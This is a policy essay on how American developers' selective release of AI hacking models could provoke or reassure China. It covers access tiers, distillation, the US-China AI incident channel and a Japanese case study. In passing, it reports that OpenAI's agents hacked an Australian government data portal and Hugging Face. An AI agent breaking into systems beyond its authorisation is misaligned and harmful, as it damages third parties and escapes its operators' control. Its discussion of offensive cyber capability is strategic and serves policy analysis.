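A rival government may fear an honest foreign ministry more than a dishonest testing firm, so a developer could vet its customers perfectly and still alarm that government. The main access rules that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 (Anthropic's June criteria for Project Glasswing, the December rules of its Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's four factors for Daybreak) contain no explicit test of how another state would interpret an approval. Anthropic's short-lived October caution about customers that mainly serve armies, spy agencies or police came closest, but the company's stated concern was that these customers might divert the capability. Either company may privately consider how rival states would react.

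The sufficiency principle calls for a supply large enough to deter an attack (at least D) but too small to threaten a rival (below T). It relies on five conditions. American arms sales to Taiwan meet some of them. Hacking models meet fewer, although the number depends largely on how the developer delivers the models.

### Separating defence from attack

A supplier can stay below T only if some of what it sells is clearly defensive. For example, sea mines off Taiwan cannot threaten Shanghai. AI models that can hack are harder to classify, because attackers and defenders both start by searching for flaws.

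How threatening a search is depends partly on who else uses the software the customer searches. If a power company finds a flaw in a program written only for its own plants, nobody can use that flaw against a Chinese utility. A flaw in Windows, Linux or a brand of industrial controller that both countries import would work in either one.

Access tiers partly restore the distinction, since Anthropic's Defense Access still stopped most of the simulated attacks in its October test. Results-only products such as Claude Security restore more of it, because the customer cannot ask for an exploit or point the model at a foreign network.

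A list of flaws still helps anyone who can write exploits. Few power companies employ such people, but most spy agencies do. The same product can therefore be almost purely defensive for a power company but not for a spy agency.

### Limiting the quantity

Developers can limit a hosted model more tightly than an arms supplier can limit missiles. They can cap each account's use and cut it off within hours, as Anthropic did in June.

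Choosing the cap is harder. Taking over a simulated network with no human defenders typically cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so $10,000 would pay for about 60 takeovers. A company with a lot of code to scan could plausibly spend that much on defence alone, so a spending cap does little unless the tier also restricts which tasks the model will do. Lohn notes that cost estimates for offensive operations vary by six orders of magnitude, which makes money a poor measure of a customer's capability.

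The developer also cannot take back what the model has already found. An exploit is easy to copy and works on every machine that has the flaw, but unlike a missile, it becomes less useful as people install the patch. If a customer stockpiled exploits before losing access, fewer of them would work over time, but the backlog of unpatched open-source flaws suggests the decline could be slow.

### What a rival can see

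Chinese officials can read the notifications that Congress receives before a major arms sale, which include details such as the number of missiles. AI developers publish nothing comparable. Anthropic did not name the roughly 150 organisations it added to Glasswing in June. According to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*, they include NATO. Chinese officials can learn from this that NATO has the model, but not what NATO may do with it.

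Published tier rules help a little, because a rival can read what each tier permits. But the rival can't tell which customers are in which tier, or whether a ministry with a defensive account has a second one with fewer safeguards.

Patches are better evidence because anyone can inspect them. When Mozilla fixes hundreds of flaws in Firefox, Chinese users receive the fixes too. But patches show only defensive work, since an agency that finds a flaw and keeps it secret leaves no public trace.

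Remote attestation might eventually let a ministry prove to a neighbour that its account runs a model version that only writes patches, but the ministry still could not show that it has no other model.

Lohn examines the claims that activity in cyberspace is hard to observe directly and that states struggle to signal their intentions there. If both are right, a supplier could show restraint without others recognizing it.

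### Passing the capability on

OpenAI bans customers from reselling access, and Anthropic requires separate approval for each service a customer offers to clients. These rules are hard to enforce against a customer that emails a list of flaws to someone else, because the developer sees only what happens on its own servers.

Government customers can also lose control of the tools they hold. Krishnan (2026), in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, recalls that hacking tools built by the US National Security Agency (NSA) leaked in 2017. Attackers then used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, which shut hospitals and crippled shipping companies. Krishnan puts the damage at $10 billion.

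A rival can also use distillation to copy a model's skills from its answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Results-only products make such copying harder because the user cannot choose the questions and sees little of the model's own output, but they do not stop a customer from forwarding the results.

### Promises a company cannot make

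Ronald Reagan could tie arms sales to peace because his government controlled the sales. Anthropic can refuse to serve a particular army, but it can't promise Beijing anything about what the US government will do with Mythos. The United States can also use its own forces to make up for a modest supply of arms to Taiwan, while Anthropic has no forces. A customer that depends on the tool alone needs more of it, which raises D.

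American officials have made the separation between company and state less convincing. In May 2026 Paul Lyons, a senior Pentagon official for cyber policy, said the line between government and industry operations "is going to blur", according to MeriTalk. He raised the possibility that private companies could take over parts of the Pentagon's cyber mission, with some tasks reserved for military personnel.

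The US government has a role in Anthropic's top tier and could negotiate limits with Beijing, but its involvement also increases suspicion about the customers.

### How selective release could provoke a rival

If one country's companies and agencies have a much better hacking model than anyone else, a rival could copy the model, rush its own program and skip some of the safety work, or attack before the gap widens.

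Krishnan, a US Navy Reserve intelligence officer, offers some support for the idea that Mythos upsets an existing balance. He says that under the American doctrine of persistent engagement, the United States and rival states break into each other's networks, which keeps the situation fairly stable. He argues that Mythos ends that stability because it could give nearly anyone coercive power that only the strongest governments used to have. He also thinks patching cannot keep pace, and cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match the model within 6 to 18 months.

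He worries mainly that the capability will spread, especially to criminals, and does not argue that restricting Mythos would itself provoke China. His essay therefore supports the claim that the model is destabilising more than the claim that its selective release is destabilising.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the argument about pre-emption. They expect a state to sabotage any rival project that seems to be heading for AI dominance. That state might start with spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training, and in the extreme case bomb data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think the threat of sabotage could discourage states from seeking dominance.

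That theory concerns the race to build far more powerful AI, not the sale of a hacking model to banks. A release could still matter if it showed rivals how far behind they were.

Both arguments concern what the developer has built more than who its customers are. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview to itself, China would have faced the same American capability without getting any of the patches. If Anthropic had published the weights, China would have had access, but so would criminals. Selective release therefore adds to the danger mainly by giving the model to military and intelligence agencies and by excluding the rival's own defenders.

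### How defensive release could calm a rival

Lohn sets out the opposing theory that if a technology helps defence more than offence, both sides have less to gain from attacking. A government that expects its power grid to survive a cyberattack has less reason to strike first in a crisis, and its rival gains less by attacking the grid. Ferren makes a related case for giving these tools to as many defenders as possible, even if some attackers get them too, because AI is likely to shift the advantage towards defence.

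The theory is weakest in assuming that AI helps defence more than attack, since Lohn finds no single answer on this. It also requires defenders to fix flaws, not just find them. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino argue that restricted access gives defenders an advantage only if government agencies share information fast enough for people to fix the flaws. They want the office that coordinates US intelligence to be a central hub for that information. This might speed up repairs in America, but it would hardly reassure Beijing, because US spies would be among the first to hear about new flaws.

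A rival might also resent the patching itself. States keep undisclosed flaws to spy or retaliate, and a campaign that fixes thousands of them destroys part of every such stockpile, including China's. A government that expects to lose its exploits soon has a reason to use them now. Lohn cites Jason Healey and Robert Jervis's argument that hacking can act as a "pressure release valve" by letting states compete without resorting to more violent attacks. If so, a state that lost this outlet might resort to them.

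Patching may not be very provocative, for two reasons. Both countries use mostly the same software, so a fix to Linux disables American exploits as well as Chinese ones and protects Chinese servers. Cyber weapons may also matter less to states than this argument implies. Lohn points out that Russia made only limited use of them in its invasion of Ukraine and preferred conventional force. China would probably most resent fixes to American power and water systems, which deprive it of a possible means of retaliation and give it nothing in return.

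### Chinese reactions to Mythos

China was already complaining about American AI hacking five weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos. On 3 March 2026, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs responded to reports that the Pentagon was talking to AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), the spokesperson accused Washington of making technology companies serve its military aims and promised to protect China's cyber security "with all measures necessary". A person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking had described the plan as a response to China. Each side thus presented its own conduct as a reaction to the other's, as in a security dilemma. But the complaint concerned a reported plan to find weaknesses for use in a conflict, so it is not evidence about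 selective release.

Later reactions did concern Mythos. Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access, and the company immediately refused. The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*, citing The New York Times, adds that the request alarmed the US National Security Council.

The best evidence about the Chinese government is an August 2026 Bloomberg report, carried in NDTV Profit's *China Is Getting More Anxious About Mythos Before Trump Meets Xi*. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said officials in Beijing feared that models like Mythos could become offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. The model's abilities caused the fear, but the complaint about access was a direct result of selective release.

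According to the same people, Beijing was planning no immediate action against American developers. It was drafting possible sanctions to use if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, rather than in response to another release. This fits what China did in June, when it put export controls on two American rare-earth firms after the Pentagon blacklisted Alibaba and BYD, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. The article adds that sanctions would do Anthropic little harm, since it does not operate in China.

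Industry reacted more openly. In June Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, presented two tools, one for finding flaws and one for defence. He said a weapon this powerful "cannot be held only by others" (Quartz, 2026). He claimed the first tool had already found 3,432 flaws. According to The Decoder, he also put the gap between the best Chinese and Western models at 20% to 30% and said China could not wait for it to close.

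In the speech, Zhou explicitly reacts to Mythos and objects specifically to others having exclusive control. But 360 had probably started work on its own system before Anthropic announced Mythos. According to SecurityWeek, 360 was already claiming AI discoveries in the weeks around the announcement, and it could hardly have built such a system in a few days. The company also sells security products, so it gains from describing an American threat that only a Chinese supplier can meet. Mythos more likely gave 360 a reason to hurry and a way to advertise.

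Even so, 360's program is the closest thing on record to escalation. According to Insurance Journal (2026), ETH Zurich researcher Eugenio Benincasa warns that China poses a particular threat because its government controls the security industry and the law forces researchers to disclose the flaws they find. If state hackers learn of those flaws before the software's makers can patch them, a tool sold for defence also helps attackers. An American official therefore has much the same reason to distrust 360 as a Chinese official has to distrust Glasswing.

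Not every Chinese observer saw a threat. One commentary translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* described the restricted release as a high-stakes bet on responsible AI. Its author thought publicising the danger could drive defensive work, whereas opening up the model might cause a catastrophe. Another commentator was pessimistic about the business prospects of open laboratories with weaker models.

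### Copying and American military use

Chinese copying of American models may support the theory that a one-sided advantage invites imitation. By Anthropic's figures, MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot AI more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek more than 150,000. In April, the White House accused China of copying on an industrial scale. In September, China's foreign ministry rejected a similar accusation in an American intelligence advisory and attributed the country's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

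The timing and the subjects of the questions suggest that Mythos did not cause the copying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already sharing information about such copying by early April, around the time of the Mythos announcement. The exchanges Anthropic described covered logic, reasoning, coding and computer vision, which any AI company wants to improve. Copying also saves money, so Chinese companies would probably have done it even if no American model could hack. The shrinking lag of open-weight models is equally poor evidence of a reaction to Mythos, since Chinese developers were trying to catch up anyway.

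For the United States, there is more evidence of military interest in Mythos than of military use. Lyons called Mythos "revolutionary warfare" and said American companies' lead gave the country a strategic advantage. The Next Web, citing TechTimes, reports that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt Mythos for its operations. Sources told TechTimes that the agency could use it against networks in countries including China and Iran. This second-hand report is not evidence that an attack took place.

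The claim matters for escalation even if it is wrong, because Beijing has to plan for the chance that it is right. The White House also told Bloomberg in August that it wanted to "widen the gap" between America and the rest of the world. Given that statement, a rival has little reason to believe that Anthropic's choice of customers limits the danger.

### The incident channel

China and the United States have begun to build direct government communication on AI, which a company could not offer. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the first AI dialogue had taken place within the latest round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the American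 account in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) both said the next round would be in November. The countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Such a channel would be useful if an AI agent strayed into the wrong network. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, cited in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, warned that if something similar happened between the United States and China, it was unclear how either could assure the other that it was not a deliberate attack. A prompt call would at least give the network's owner another explanation to consider. It would not prove that explanation, because a government behind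 a real attack could make the same call.

Progress since September has been modest. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is also unclear what counts as an incident; candidates include the theft of a model, an AI-assisted break-in and a market crash.

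Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026), but the leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said in an interview afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In the same interview, Bessent called the American lead in AI the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should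 involve humans, Bessent says*).

Governments may also lack information to share through the channel. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has broader powers over its companies, but divides those powers among several ministries and agencies.

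The channel can't be attributed to Mythos alone, because the talks also covered trade and OpenAI's agents had in the meantime broken into Hugging Face and other systems. The largest dispute before the Shenzhen meeting was over computer chips. On 16 November Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

Nothing announced so far requires either country to tell the other who receives a restricted model. Such notifications, like those Congress receives about arms sales, would support the sufficiency principle more than a hotline for reporting accidents would, but they seem unlikely soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers any arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

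### A power company and a cyber command

Suppose two organisations in Japan apply to an American developer. A power company wants to find and fix flaws in its own systems. The military's cyber command wants a model that writes exploits and can run a whole attack. Both are honest about their plans, and both would pass an identity check. The comparison below assumes the developer offers the company a results-only product and the command a model with few safeguards.

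| | Power company | Cyber command |
|---|---|---|
| **How it would deter** | By making a blackout harder to cause | Mainly by threatening to strike back |
| **What China could see** | Perhaps public patches and the supplier's product rules | Very little |
| **What remains if access ends** | Repaired systems and a list of old flaws | Exploits, and any access to foreign networks already gained |
| **What it might pass on** | Flaws that mostly endanger the company itself | Exploits, to allied agencies |
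| **China's likely worry** | Losing a way to disrupt Japan in a war | An attack on its own networks |

The sufficiency principle works fairly well for the power company. Better patching makes the company harder to attack, and a product that only scans the company's own code gives China little to fear. If the developer later withdraws access, what remains is mostly harmless.

Even this customer poses some threat to China. American bases in Japan rely on local power, so a Chinese planner could see a better-protected grid as a way to keep those bases running during a war over Taiwan, much as air defences can protect an advancing army. China might object, but it would struggle to present patches to a civilian grid as preparation for an attack, and it could respond by patching its own grid.

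The cyber command is much harder to supply safely. Lohn points out that governments also break into rival networks to detect or disrupt attacks, so the command could use the model defensively. But China would see the same intrusion whether the command was looking for signs of an attack or preparing to cause a blackout.

Its exploits might also threaten without deterring much. A particular exploit can deter China only if China knows about it, but once China knows which flaw the exploit uses, it can fix the flaw. The command therefore has to keep the details secret. It could announce that it has the model without naming targets, which might deter some attacks but would also encourage China to prepare for the worst. For this customer, D may well be as high as T, in which case no amount would deter China without also threatening it.

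A developer could offer the command the same scanning product as the power company, for use on Japan's military networks. That would help protect the networks, but the command has staff who can turn a list of flaws into exploits, and the developer could not see them do it. The developer could also let the model act only on approved network addresses, much as Israel reportedly let Estonia use Pegasus but not on Russian numbers. This would stop the model from attacking China directly, but the command could still copy a working exploit and run it from its own machines. If neither limit is reliable enough, the developer can only refuse, as Israel reportedly did with Ukraine, which would leave an ally without a capability that its rival may be developing anyway.
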